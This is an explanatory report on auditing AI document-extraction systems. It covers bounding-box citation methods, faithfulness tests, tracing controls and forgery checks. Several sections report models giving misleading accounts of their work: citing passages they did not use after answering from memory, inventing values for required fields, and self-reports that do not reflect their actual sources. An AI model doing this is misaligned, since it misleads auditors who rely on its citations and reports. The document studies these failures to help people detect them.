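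The localiser could misplace the box when a value appears more than once on a page, because its training penalises the squared distance between the predicted and correct coordinates. Suppose a total appears in the totals row at a height of 820 and again on the remittance slip at 940, and the training examples mark each equally often. If the localiser can't predict which one is marked, it minimises the penalty by predicting the average, 880. The box would then fall between them and contain neither total.

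### Agents that use several tools

In ARIAL, a language model acts as an agent that can run OCR, search the text, get an answer from another model, do arithmetic, and locate the result. For the invoice total, it would search for words such as "total due", pass the matching lines to the answering model, and look for 1,284.00 in the OCR text. If it finds several matches, it chooses between them using the question's keywords and the lines it retrieved earlier.

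This design can handle some calculated values. If the agent adds up several amounts, it returns a box around each of them. For an average income, a reviewer would see boxes around the six salaries instead of one around an unrelated number.

Mohammadshirazi and colleagues report an mAP of 50.1 on DocVQA and 60.2 on a set of receipts. When they replaced the agent with a fixed sequence of the same tools, the DocVQA score fell to 44.2. DocVAL scored 82.4 on DocVQA, but its test set was filtered, so that score may not be comparable with the 50.1. Some researchers worked on both systems.

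ARIAL took an average of 3.2 seconds per question, compared with 0.4 to 1.2 seconds for three simpler systems. OCR took 2.0 of the 3.2 seconds. Asking 40 separate questions to extract 40 fields from one page would take 128 seconds, or about 50 if the system ran OCR once and reused the result. ARIAL ran on four high-end graphics processors, so its hardware is a drawback as well as its speed.

### Evidence graphs for long documents

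Xiang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *DocTrace*, address documents of dozens of pages. Their system works in three stages:

1. A model looks at small images of all pages and selects those it needs.
2. A parser divides the selected pages into blocks, such as paragraphs and tables, and gives each block an identifier and a box.
3. The model builds a graph that links blocks to intermediate conclusions and finally to the answer.

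On the invoice, the graph might link the summary, the totals row and the remittance slip to the conclusion that the total is 1,284.00. If the slip showed 1,184.00 after a credit, the graph could also include the credit. For a contract, it could show that an amendment replaced the original end date.

The underlying model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 38.5 percent of the questions in a test whose documents averaged 47.5 pages. DocTrace raised this to 52.9 percent. It also took 7.3 seconds per question instead of 15.0 and used fewer than half as many input tokens, because it read only the selected pages at high resolution. The main drawback was that training required almost 37,000 generated examples.

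In DocTrace's graphs, 99.5 percent of the cited block identifiers were valid, meaning that the blocks existed but not necessarily that they supported the answer. The F1 score for citing the right pages was 72.5 percent. When Xiang and colleagues hid the cited blocks, the model changed its answer in 83 percent of the cases tested, compared with 10 percent when they hid other blocks.

Most of the remaining difficulty was finding the right pages. For questions that needed several pages, the first stage found all of them only 46.5 percent of the time. When it did, the system answered 60.2 percent of these questions correctly, almost the same as for questions that needed one page. Selecting too many pages also caused errors. On questions that the document couldn't answer, the system made up an answer 29 percent of the time when it selected one page and 44 percent when it selected three or more.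 An auditor checking such a graph should therefore look at which pages the system never opened as well as which blocks it cited.

### Location features in commercial APIs

Companies that buy access to a model depend on the locations its programming interface (API) returns. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, as of November 2026, describes a feature that links Claude's statements to passages in the supplied documents. For a PDF, it returns the quoted text and a page number, but no bounding box to show where the text is on the page. It can't cite images, so a scanned invoice without a text layer gets no citations.

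The feature also fits poorly with the usual way of requesting extracted data. If the prompt asks for JSON only, the response may contain few citations or none. Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field and converting the lines to structured data afterwards. Even then, the API doesn't guarantee a citation for every value, so the customer's code has to check for missing ones. According to Anthropic's example code, the feature never cites documents or locations that the customer didn't supply. It can still cite a real passage that doesn't support the value.

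A customer can get more precise locations by dividing the document into blocks first. The feature keeps these blocks unchanged and returns the number of the block it cites. If each block is one OCR line and the customer has stored that line's bounding box, the citation leads to a place on the page, much as in LMDX. This also works for scans and requires no training or access to the model's weights. The customer is still responsible for the quality of the OCR.

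Microsoft's reference page *Content Analyzers* states that fields in Azure Content Understanding, an extraction service, can carry a confidence score and an encoded source position. Customers have to switch these on. The service then returns page numbers and boxes, even for fields whose values the model generates, according to an answer on Microsoft's support site. For generated values, the box can at most mark supporting text.

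Microsoft's *From Sync APIs to support for the GPT-5 model series* (2026) announced that the service now combines extraction and grounding more closely. In the company's own tests, this cut token use by up to 28 percent and raised average accuracy by up to 3 percent. The announcement does not report what share of the boxes were correct. A preview version also has an agentic mode for long contracts and financial filings, but this mode can take longer and use more tokens.

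Smaller vendors offer similar features. Nutrient's *Citations and confidence* describes labels for the type of match and optional boxes for each field. LandingAI converts the document to text, then extracts values in a separate step. The conversion step produces the boxes. The extraction step returns a source range only if the evidence appears in the converted text, so it can't point to a totals row that the conversion missed.

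### Choosing a method

For ordinary invoices, a reasonable design is to have the model cite OCR lines, check that each value is on its cited line, and then search for other places with the same value. The evidence record could then list all three totals. If the check fails, the system should leave the location empty and send the value to a person, because a misleading box is worse than none. The more expensive methods make sense for documents on which this fails often:

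| Method | Training needed | Access to model weights | Typical failure | Suitable documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching to OCR words | None | Not needed | Marks the wrong occurrence, or finds nothing for reformatted and calculated values | Invoices and forms with clearly printed values |
| Citing OCR lines (LMDX) | Helpful, but not essential in principle | Needed only for training | Repeats OCR errors, and can't separate equal values on one line | Forms, tables and contracts with good OCR |
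| Writing coordinates (VISA, DocVAL) | Tens of thousands of examples with boxes | Needed | Marks the wrong section, especially in unfamiliar layouts | Large numbers of documents with similar layouts |
| Separate localiser (DocExplainerV0) | For the localiser only | Not needed for the answering model | Draws an imprecise box, possibly between two valid places | Documents whose values can't be matched word for word, after testing |
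| Agent or evidence graph (ARIAL, DocTrace) | For some of the models | Needed for the models to be trained | Misses a page, or takes too long | Long contracts and values that depend on several passages |

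## Does the cited passage show what the model actually used?

Suppose a system extracts the payment term from a supplier contract. It returns "30 days" and marks clause 7, which sets a term of 30 days, so both the value and the location are right. But 30 days is a very common payment term, so the model may have produced "30" by default and then found a clause that matched. The citation would look the same either way. If the next contract sets a term of 45 days, a model that uses the clause will return 45, while one that defaults to the common term may return 30 again.

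A passage supports a value if it shows that the value is right, and the citation is faithful if the model also relied on the passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction for systems that retrieve passages and cite them in their answers. The paper uses the term "post-rationalization" for cases where a model answers from memory and then searches for a passage that agrees.

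Some people use these words differently. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), a test of field extraction, uses "faithfulness" to mean that values are grounded in the page, which is closer to support. A vendor that advertises faithful citations may mean only that the cited text agrees with the value.

### When habit overrides the page

Researchers have studied this with pictures that break a familiar pattern. *CounterCount* (2026) tested 16 multimodal models on images in which a subject had an unusual number of some feature. Accuracy fell from 91.6 percent on ordinary images to 49.5 percent on the altered ones, and most wrong answers gave the usual number. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a small model counted correctly in 138 ordinary images. After each image was edited to change the correct count, the model repeated its old answer for 131 of them.

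Larger models make the same mistake. On the edited counting images in *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 15.1 percent of the questions correctly and 84.5 percent with the answer that prior expectation would suggest. These tests use images designed to mislead, so they don't measure the error rate on contracts, but they show that a model can score well on ordinary cases without looking closely.

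In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran a similar test on text. They replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original value, it had answered from memory.

In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2 percent for the smallest model to 13.3 percent for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. It was 15.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody knows whether the trend continues in today's much larger models. In the four models with 3 billion parameters or more, 89 to 100 percent of the answers from memory still carried a citation, about the same share as for other answers.

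The share also depended on how far the false date was from the true one. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the share was 8.5 percent when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 17.6 percent when it was 120 to 200 years off. If extraction works the same way, models are most likely to miss the most unusual contract terms, which may be the ones an auditor most wants to find.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect these answers from memory with a separate model that judges whether a passage supports a claim, but it did no better than chance. They conclude that support checks can't detect the problem. In their test on Qwen2.5-7B, however, simply searching the cited passage for the answer's value would have separated the answers from memory from the other cited answers almost perfectly. The passage contained the value for none of the 35 answers from memory, compared with 96.5 percent of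 the others.

An extraction system can catch wrong values by comparing each one with the cited line, as LMDX does. This check would reject "30 days" for a clause that reads "45 days". If the model gives its usual value without using the clause and the two happen to match, the check can't detect this, but the value is still correct. The check helps little with fields whose value isn't written in the text, such as whether a contract allows termination after a change of ownership.

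### Citations that follow matching words

Wallat and colleagues tested citations by adding a few words from a model's answer to another passage and asking the question again. The model, Command R+, was built to cite its sources. It cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when the passage was random, and in 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article was still there.

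This happened for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on a set drawn from other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also compared each result with a run without the planted words. When they planted words in passages that the model already cited for something else, it cited those passages 79 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent without the planted words, so the planted words do not explain the high rate.

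They also tested three models that other researchers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, although the test could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

Planting shows that a citation can follow matching words, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may well have got its information about Ledger from the right article and then cited the wrong one. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B with a relevant and an irrelevant document, and copied internal values from one run into the other to see which values controlled the citation.

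The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal representation of its answer was not among the most decisive factors. A model can therefore decide to cite in parallel with answering, rather than on the basis of its answer. The evidence comes from one fairly small model and simple questions about single facts. If the finding holds more widely, a model's citation is about as useful to an auditor as a text search done after the model has answered.

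### Hiding part of the page

A more direct test is to hide a region and see whether the answer changes or becomes less likely. De Grandis and colleagues used a method of this kind, called MAPPET, to label the evidence in DocAttriBench. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The log of the perplexity is the average of −log P over the tokens of the answer, where P is the probability that the model gives each token. The score of a region is:

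score = log(perplexity with the region masked) − log(perplexity with the full page)

Suppose the answer "30 days" consists of two tokens:

| What is hidden | P("30") | P("days") | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.90 | – |
| Clause 7, for a model that depends on it | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Clause 7, for a model that would guess 30 anyway | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

In the second row, hiding the clause doubles the perplexity, so the clause's score is the log of 2, or 0.69. MAPPET masks each paragraph, table or figure in turn and selects the one with the highest score. It discards the example if that score is below 0.1 or the runner-up is less than 0.1 behind.

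Three annotators marked the evidence in 100 random examples from each source. For the scanned documents from DocVQA, MAPPET's choice matched one of their boxes in 98.9 percent of the examples it had not discarded, or 88.0 percent if examples with flawed answers count as errors. By that stricter count, the figure was 74.6 percent for pages from one collection of long documents. Because the annotators marked where the answer appears on the page, a match confirms that MAPPET found support for the answer but not that a model relied on that region.

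A second test does give evidence about reliance. De Grandis and colleagues masked the selected region in 1,600 examples, and separately a random region of the same size. They ran the test on InternVL2.5-8B, which had played no part in the labelling. Masking the selected region made the answer less likely in 88.9 percent of the examples, and the average drop in log probability per token was four times as large as for the random region (0.714 against 0.178). These examples had already passed MAPPET's filter, so the effect is probably weaker on ordinary pages.

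MAPPET works poorly when the same fact appears twice on a page. If the invoice total is in both the totals row and the remittance slip on page 3, the model can still read one when the other is hidden. Both regions then score close to zero, and MAPPET discards the example. This is acceptable when building a benchmark, but not when auditing a disputed invoice. One remedy is to hide every copy at once. If the answer then becomes much less likely, the model depended on at least one of them, although the test can't show which.

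A model that has memorized an answer can still give it when the passage containing it is removed. The low score in the last row of the table could therefore mean that the model ignored clause 7, or that it read the clause but could also have guessed the answer without it. Abbas and colleagues found that removing one passage at a time identified answers from memory poorly, scoring 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen2.5-7B could have given 220 of its answers without any passages, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of them.

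Editing the value is therefore a better test than hiding it. If the tester changes clause 7 to read "45 days", the model must either follow the page or give its usual answer. Editing also works on closed models because the tester needs only the answer, whereas MAPPET needs token probabilities with and without the region.

### Answering again from selected regions

Hormazábal and colleagues' system, EaGERS, takes the opposite approach and hides everything except the supposed evidence. As Hormazábal, Cerezo-Costas and Karatzas (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Explanations in Vision–Language Models for Document Visual Question Answering*, describe it, the system works in four steps:

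1. A multimodal model describes in words where the answer is on the page.
2. A program divides the page into a grid of 50 cells, and three other models compare each cell with the description.
3. The program keeps the 15 cells that match best, with a small margin, and blacks out the rest.
4. The first model answers the question again from what remains.

With most of the page hidden, the share of exactly correct answers on DocVQA rose from 71.2 to 74.5 percent. Without the margin, it fell to 66.7 percent, probably because the grid cut through some of the answers. The average time per question rose from 7.2 to 17.5 seconds. For the 400,000 values in the earlier example, this would add about 1,100 hours of computing.

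The second answer can't come from the blacked-out text, which is an advantage for an auditor. It could still come from memory, because a model that always answers "30 days" would do so whichever 15 cells were left visible. A company could check for this by blacking out the selected cells instead and seeing whether the model still gives the same answer. Hormazábal and colleagues did not compare the selected cells with known answer locations. A reviewer would also still have to search almost a third of the page.

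### Attention maps

Some developers show users a heat map of the model's attention, the internal weights that control how much each part of the input contributes at each step. If the map is brightest over clause 7, users may naturally conclude that the model took the answer from there.

In *Magnifying What Matters*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned text into page images so that they knew exactly where the evidence was, then tested four open models. In the middle and later layers, attention concentrated on the right text almost as strongly when the answer was wrong as when it was right. When the researchers enlarged the evidence by half and changed nothing else, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on 1,000 questions rose from 31.5 to 47.9 percent, so the model had often attended to the right text but failed to use it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, had reported the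 same pattern for images in which people had marked the evidence.

Other results give more support to attention as evidence of what a model used. In *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026), the key regions were involved in 13.1 percent of the attention links between parts of the image when the answer was right, but only 4.2 percent when it was wrong. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), masking the regions that a specially trained model attended to lowered the model's accuracy from 83.8 to 36.5 percent, while masking random regions lowered it only to 77.7 percent.

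Attention can identify what a model depends on, but someone has to confirm this for each model with a test like masking. Even then, high attention on the right clause is poor evidence that the value is right. Gröpl, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gradient Grounding*, argue that attention maps may reflect how a model routes information internally rather than the evidence behind its output. They instead calculate how strongly each part of the image affects the model's uncertainty about its next token. In one example, attention pointed to the wrong part of a table and led to the answer 6, while their method found the right row and the correct answer, 696.

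### Written reasoning

An auditor might also search a model's reasoning trace for signs of what it used. One common test adds a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, researchers often count its reasoning as unfaithful. However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

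Other researchers change the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews tests on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a mistake, the model probably didn't depend on that step. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies the idea to checklists and scoring rubrics. It corrects or alters the model's checklist and tests whether the final decision changes to match. The same test would suit a benefits office whose model ticks off eligibility criteria.

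*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research finding that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. Copying a payment term takes hardly any reasoning, so the model's explanation of how it found the term is weak evidence of what it used. The reasoning is probably more informative when the model has to work out an end date from a start date, a duration and an amendment.

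Asking the model directly is no more reliable. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) examined models' reports of whether an answer came from the document or from what they already knew. In some tests, the researchers replaced the model's internal record of the document with that of an irrelevant one. The model could quote the new document, but its report stayed the same. Replacing the internal record of the question often changed the report.

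### Does an auditor need faithfulness?

On one view, a cited passage only needs to support the answer. If clause 7 sets a term of 30 days, then "30 days" is right, however the model arrived at it. Nobody asks whether a clerk read a number twice or half remembered it if it matches the document. This view is hard to fault for an audit of a single value.

The opposing view concerns values that nobody checks. Suppose 95 percent of a company's contracts have 30-day terms. A model that always answers "30 days" is 95 percent accurate, and so is a model that reads every clause but misreads one in 20. The company then buys a competitor whose contracts are split evenly between 30-day and 45-day terms. On the competitor's contracts, the first model's accuracy falls to 50 percent, while the second model's stays at about 95 percent. The earlier accuracy figure was correct for both models, but it was a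 good guide to accuracy on the new contracts only for the second.

Ordinary support checks can reveal part of this difference. All of the first model's errors are in contracts with unusual terms, so an auditor who looks at which values were wrong, or who samples unusual contracts, would notice the pattern without knowing anything about the model's internals. The checks won't reveal this pattern if the old contracts contain no unusual terms.

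A comparison of several extraction systems could show how much faithfulness tests add to support checks. Researchers would choose systems that are equally accurate on a company's past documents and measure how often each one returns the new value when a value in a document is edited. They would then score the same systems on the next year's documents, including those from new suppliers. Auditors need to test faithfulness if the systems that ignored more edits also lose more accuracy and a sample of unusual documents would not have predicted the loss. If such a sample predicts the loss just as well, support checks are enough. None of the studies above made this comparison.

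A company can run the first half of this test on its own system. It could change the payment term in copies of 200 contracts and count how often the system still returns the old one. If that never happens, the true rate for similar edits is probably below 1.5 percent. The company has to change the term everywhere it appears, including in headings and summaries. Abbas and colleagues at first left the original values in the passage titles, which roughly doubled their estimate of how often models answered from memory.

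## Which errors does a correct source location leave hidden?

Auditors check records against documents in two directions. In vouching, they start from a recorded value, such as "total due = 1,284.00" in the accounts, and check it against the source document, such as an invoice. This reveals values that are wrong or have no basis. In tracing, they start from the document and look for the entry that each line should have produced. This reveals omissions.

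A source location makes it faster to check an extracted value against the document (vouching), but it doesn't help reviewers find data that the extraction missed (tracing), since a missing row has no location to check. Reviewers can also miss errors when vouching, because a location can correctly mark the text a value came from even if the clause no longer applies or the document is forged.

### Tracing dropped rows

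Zhang and colleagues found in ExtractBench that extraction systems fail on long documents mostly by leaving out whole records. Their precision and recall figures show that vouching, which checks returned values against the source, would reveal little of this. On documents of more than 50 pages, 83.7 percent of the values that Gemini 3.5 Flash returned were right, but it found only 26.5 percent of the values it should have found.

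If a list of creditors contains 1,000 values, the model, performing at those average rates, returns about 317, of which 265 are correct. An auditor who vouches all 317 finds the 52 wrong values but none of the nearly 700 missing ones. The coding agent Codex did much better, but its recall (78.6 percent) was still well below its precision (94.0 percent).

Whole documents can also be missing from the output. Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing for 43 of the benchmark's 370 documents, nearly always because of a size or schema limit.

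### Counting rows and checking totals

The basic tracing controls need only counting and addition:

1. Compare the list of files received with the list of files that produced records.
2. Find out how many rows each table should have, for example from printed line numbers or from the number of amounts that OCR finds in a column.
3. Compare that number with the rows the system returned.
4. Add up the returned amounts and compare the sum with a control total, which is a total that comes from somewhere other than the extracted rows.

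Suppose the example invoice has five lines: desks for 700.00, chairs for 400.00, lamps for 100.00, delivery for 60.00, and a delivery discount of −60.00. These amounts add up to the printed net amount of 1,200.00, which serves as the control total.

| What the system returns | Rows | Sum | Row count | Control total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five lines, correctly | 5 | 1,200.00 | Pass | Pass |
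| No lamps | 4 | 1,100.00 | Fail | Fail |
| No lamps, but delivery twice | 5 | 1,160.00 | Pass | Fail |
| No delivery and no discount | 3 | 1,200.00 | Fail | Pass |
| Desks for 400.00 and chairs for 700.00 | 5 | 1,200.00 | Pass | Pass |

In the last row, the amount for the desks is 300.00 too low and the amount for the chairs is 300.00 too high, so the two errors cancel out and both controls pass. The company pays the right total, but it will claim too much if it later returns the chairs. A cross-field rule, which tests whether related values are consistent, can catch this. For example, if the invoice lists two desks at 350.00 each, the line amount has to be 700.00.

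A model can also get a sum wrong by counting subtotals. In an example from *DenTab* (2026), a dataset of dental cost estimates, a model added up a table and answered 180.00. A system that removed the subtotal row got the correct answer, 90.00. This system had a model write a short program to do the calculation, then ran the program with ordinary code, which makes the arithmetic exact. But another model had reconstructed the table first, so any row it dropped would also be missing from the sum.

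The control total has to be independent of the extracted rows. If the model misses the lamps and then calculates a net amount of 1,100.00 from the remaining lines, the sum will match. Code can avoid this by taking the total from the OCR text, the purchase order or the supplier's monthly statement.

### Marking text that no value used

Counts and totals can reveal omissions from tables, but not a missed sentence that changes the meaning of a contract or a missed credit note at the foot of a page. To help reviewers find these, software can take all the OCR words, remove those inside the bounding boxes of extracted values, and highlight the amounts, dates and names that remain. If a remittance slip mentions a credit of 100.00 and the schema has no field for credits, the credit stays highlighted.

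This control depends on accurate boxes. With the word-level accuracy that ExtractBench measured, many amounts that the system used would appear unused, and reviewers might soon ignore the highlighting. The software could instead remove the highlighting from every word that matches an extracted value, but then it wouldn't highlight a dropped line for 60.00 if another line for 60.00 had been extracted. The method also can't highlight text that the OCR missed. It probably works best on short forms and invoices, where most amounts should end up in some field.

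### Vouching values for empty fields

A model may fill a field even though the document contains no answer. Usman (2026) tested this in *PhantomFill* by asking 13 models questions they could not answer from their input. One input was a social media post with 12,400 likes but no visible replies, and the question was how people had reacted.

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials when it answered in ordinary prose, and in all 40 when it had to fill required JSON fields. It invented none when the fields also allowed "insufficient evidence". Ten of the 13 models invented an answer every time the fields were required. The extra option helped the nine open models less, and they still invented answers in 60 to 100 percent of trials.

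The type of field also mattered. Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for untranscribed calls. In all 20 trials it chose a customer mood from a fixed list, but it never made up a quote, because the free-text field let it write that none was available. It took high priority and three earlier contacts as signs of frustration. If a system drew a box around "priority: high", a reviewer would see real text that seems to support the answer.

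These inputs were short texts rather than scanned forms. Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026), in *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, tested models on 49 real handwritten maternity records from South Africa. GPT-5.4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 6 percent. When the models couldn't interpret a field, they left it blank, chose a plausible alternative or made something up, without flagging the problem.

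An invented value can even have a matching source if the system first converts the page to text. In *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Mistral OCR 4.1 added a table of percentages that was not in the document. An extraction model could take a value from that table, and a program checking the source would find it in the converted text. Reviewers therefore need to check values against the original page image. On an older accuracy score, this output got 98.6 out of 100, the same as an output without the invented table. On the researchers' new score, the two outputs got 58.7 and 100. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells the system that got 100, but it is easy to verify that the table was invented.

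### When the model corrects a misprint

Suppose the supplier had mistakenly printed a total of 1,248.00 on the example invoice, and the model returns 1,284.00, the correct sum of the net amount and tax. The box marks the printed total exactly, and the sum check passes because the model has corrected the error the check was meant to find. Only comparing the returned characters with the printed ones reveals the problem.

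It is unclear how often this happens with amounts, because the scrambled-word test by Lee and colleagues left numbers unchanged. It was uncommon even with words. Their figures imply that Qwen3.5-4B restored about 1 percent of all scrambled words and olmOCR-2-7B about 3 percent.

In a separate test, Qwen3-VL-4B had to read a single highlighted word whose letters had been altered. It returned the original word instead of the altered one in 4.9 percent of cases when the letters were scrambled and in 6.0 percent when they were replaced with similar-looking ones. It never did so when the replacement letters were random, presumably because nothing suggested a familiar word. The last result is mildly reassuring for account numbers, which look random, but less so for totals, because a model can work out a total from the other amounts.

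Systems still misread random codes. Lee and colleagues had systems extract ten-character product codes from 150 real documents. The median F1 score was 68.6 percent for models that read the page images directly and 93.5 percent for pipelines that transcribed the page first and passed the text to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The direct models were all small, so larger ones might narrow the gap.

When the researchers told two models to transcribe everything exactly as it appeared, the additional errors caused by altered text fell by 30 to 48 percent, but both models made slightly more errors on unaltered pages. Other remedies may work in one language but not in another. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that changes to how a model runs often had opposite effects on Greek and Arabic.

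The corrections are also inconsistent. In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, one model corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept "permamentes". An auditor therefore can't assume that a model that preserved one mistake also preserved the others. The traditional OCR system in the study did not correct spelling, but it misread some characters.

### Blurred and damaged pages

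When part of a number is illegible, a model should output the legible part and leave a gap for the rest. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, built a test for this from invoices, identity cards and prescriptions with simulated damage. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scored about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on accuracy without invented readings, which suggests that models can learn to guess less.

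Testing a model on a second photograph of the same page can reveal that it guessed. *DocIntent* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about documents photographed under four different conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 57.5 on average but only 30.5 for consistency across the four photographs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.0 and 75.5.

Huang and colleagues also let the model use image repair tools, such as one that removes shadows. This raised Gemini's consistency to 80.0. But such tools can blur or distort text, so the system compared the image before and after each repair and undid harmful repairs. The evidence record should contain the original image, because a box on a repaired image may mark a character that the repair changed.

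### Right text in the wrong role

An annual report often prints this year's revenue beside last year's. If the system takes the figure from last year's column, a box drawn tightly around that figure will match the extracted value but may cut off the year above it. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on US company filings, lists the wrong fiscal period as a separate type of error. A reviewer can catch many of these errors by checking the column heading whenever the new value is identical to the one recorded a year earlier.

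Citations of replaced contract clauses are harder to catch. The original contract may set a payment term of 30 days and a later amendment 45 days. A box around "30 days" in the original marks the correct location, but nothing on that page shows that the term has changed. Companies could give a second model a register of amendments and ask it to check whether a cited document is still in force.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this arrangement with 48 internet technical documents that later ones had replaced. With a correct register, the checking models caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would have done. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the register. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each model caught:

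| Checking model | With both documents only | With both documents and the incomplete register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

All four models did worse with the register than without it, although they had the same documents in both cases. When warned that the register was incomplete, all except Gemma recovered most of the catches they had lost. The warning also brought back false alarms about documents that later ones had updated but not replaced. The test covers whole documents rather than single clauses, but a company whose contract register lacks an amendment could easily have the same problem. Completing the register, for example by asking the other party for a list of all amendments, is the more reliable remedy.

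Handwritten corrections can also change which text is valid. One invoice in *When Ink Meets Pixel* (Bhat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has its number, 437346, crossed out and 246952 written beside it. A system that returns the printed number can mark its exact location on the page and still be wrong. On 216 financial documents with such marks, existing models had F1 scores between 0.50 and 0.81, even though the prompt explained what the marks meant. A small model the researchers trained for the task scored 0.83.

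These scores cover every word on the page, so they don't show how many corrections the models missed. Two people's transcriptions of the documents also differed, with an average similarity of 0.77. An evidence record should keep both the printed and the handwritten number, since a handwritten change could be a legitimate correction or tampering.

### Wrong units and signs

Normalisation can also change a sign. On a credit note, "(84.00)" means that the supplier owes the customer 84.00, because the brackets mark a negative amount. If the code drops the brackets, the accounts show that the customer owes the supplier 84.00, an error of 168.00, even though the box still marks the right text.

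A sum check can catch a single wrong sign, but not a mistake in scale that affects every amount. If a table is in thousands and the code ignores this, all the values are a thousand times too small and still add up. Comparing them with last year's values would reveal the difference in scale.

*FinVerBench* (2026) tests whether models notice errors in financial statements. It creates the errors by breaking sums, links between statements, or the match between last year's closing balance and this year's opening balance. Rules that check these relationships also suit extracted accounts. The altered figures are off by 0.5 to 20 percent, so a rule that tolerates differences of 1 percent to allow for rounding would miss the smallest errors.

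Software that measures errors can also overlook them. While developing their score, Doulcet and colleagues found that it treated a change from 35 to 3.5 in a table as little more than rewording. The score gave the penalty they wanted in only 56 percent of the tested tables before they changed the rule, and in 98 percent afterward.

### A second independent reader

A company can have a second system extract the same fields without seeing the first system's answers. Ordinary code then converts both sets of values to the same format and compares them, and a person reviews the differences. Agreement is stronger evidence when the two systems work differently, such as when one reads page images and the other uses traditional OCR.

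In the earlier example, 4,000 of 400,000 values were wrong. If the second system also gets 1 percent of values wrong, independently of the first, both will be wrong for only about 40 values. If it repeats a quarter of the first system's mistakes, 1,000 wrong values will pass.

Zhang and colleagues warn that systems from the same family share mistakes. They used several different systems to build the answer key for ExtractBench's real documents, and provisionally accepted a value when all of them agreed. A mistake that every system made could therefore have entered the key.

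Asking a model to compare two finished outputs is a weaker check. Doulcet and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 judge pairs of outputs that both contained errors, and it preferred the one with the more serious error 29 percent of the time. They tried only one model and one prompt, so others may do better.

### Forged and altered documents

If a fraudster replaces the bank account number on a supplier's invoice before the company receives it, the system can read the false number correctly and mark its exact location. Every row is present, the amounts add up, and a second reader finds the same number. The hash in the evidence record shows only that the file has not changed since it arrived.

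AI has made convincing fakes easier to produce, and Brouckaert argues in *When seeing is no longer believing* that workflows should check whether the evidence can be trusted. Brouckaert works for the software company Netcall, so this is a vendor's opinion, but such checks were needed long before AI.

A digital signature is the strongest check on a file. The issuer computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key. The recipient's software uses the issuer's public key to test whether the signature matches the file. If someone changes one digit of the account number, the test fails. The recipient must get the public key from a trusted source, because a fraudster can sign a forged invoice with a different key.

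Many invoices and payslips have no signature. For an invoice, a clerk can compare the bank details with the supplier's existing record. If they differ, the clerk can call the supplier on a number from that record, because the number on the invoice may be the fraudster's. For a payslip, the lender can ask the employer or request bank statements directly from the bank.

Authentication also doesn't prove that the content is true. A real supplier can send a properly signed invoice for desks it never delivered. To catch this, the company has to compare the invoice with its own purchase order and delivery records.

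### Which controls inherit the model's mistakes

Most of these controls can run without AI. They lose much of their value if the numbers they compare come from the same model:

| Control | Does it need AI? | When it repeats the model's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Row count | No, if the document numbers its rows | The extraction model also supplies the expected count |
| Control total | No | The model calculated the total from its own incomplete rows |
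| Cross-field rules | No | The model changed a value to make it fit the others |
| Marking unused text | Only OCR | The model and the control use the same faulty OCR text |
| Second reader | Usually | Both systems misread the page in the same way |
| Register of amendments | No, if people maintain it | The same model built the register and missed an amendment |
| Document authentication | No | The clerk calls a phone number that the model took from the forged invoice |

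## Which values should a person check, and do reviewers catch the errors?

Control totals, cross-field rules and second readers all pass doubtful values to a person. Most organisations can't afford to have people check all the other values, so they have to decide which ones to accept without review. They also need to know how many errors reviewers will find in the values they check.

### Accepting some values and reviewing the rest

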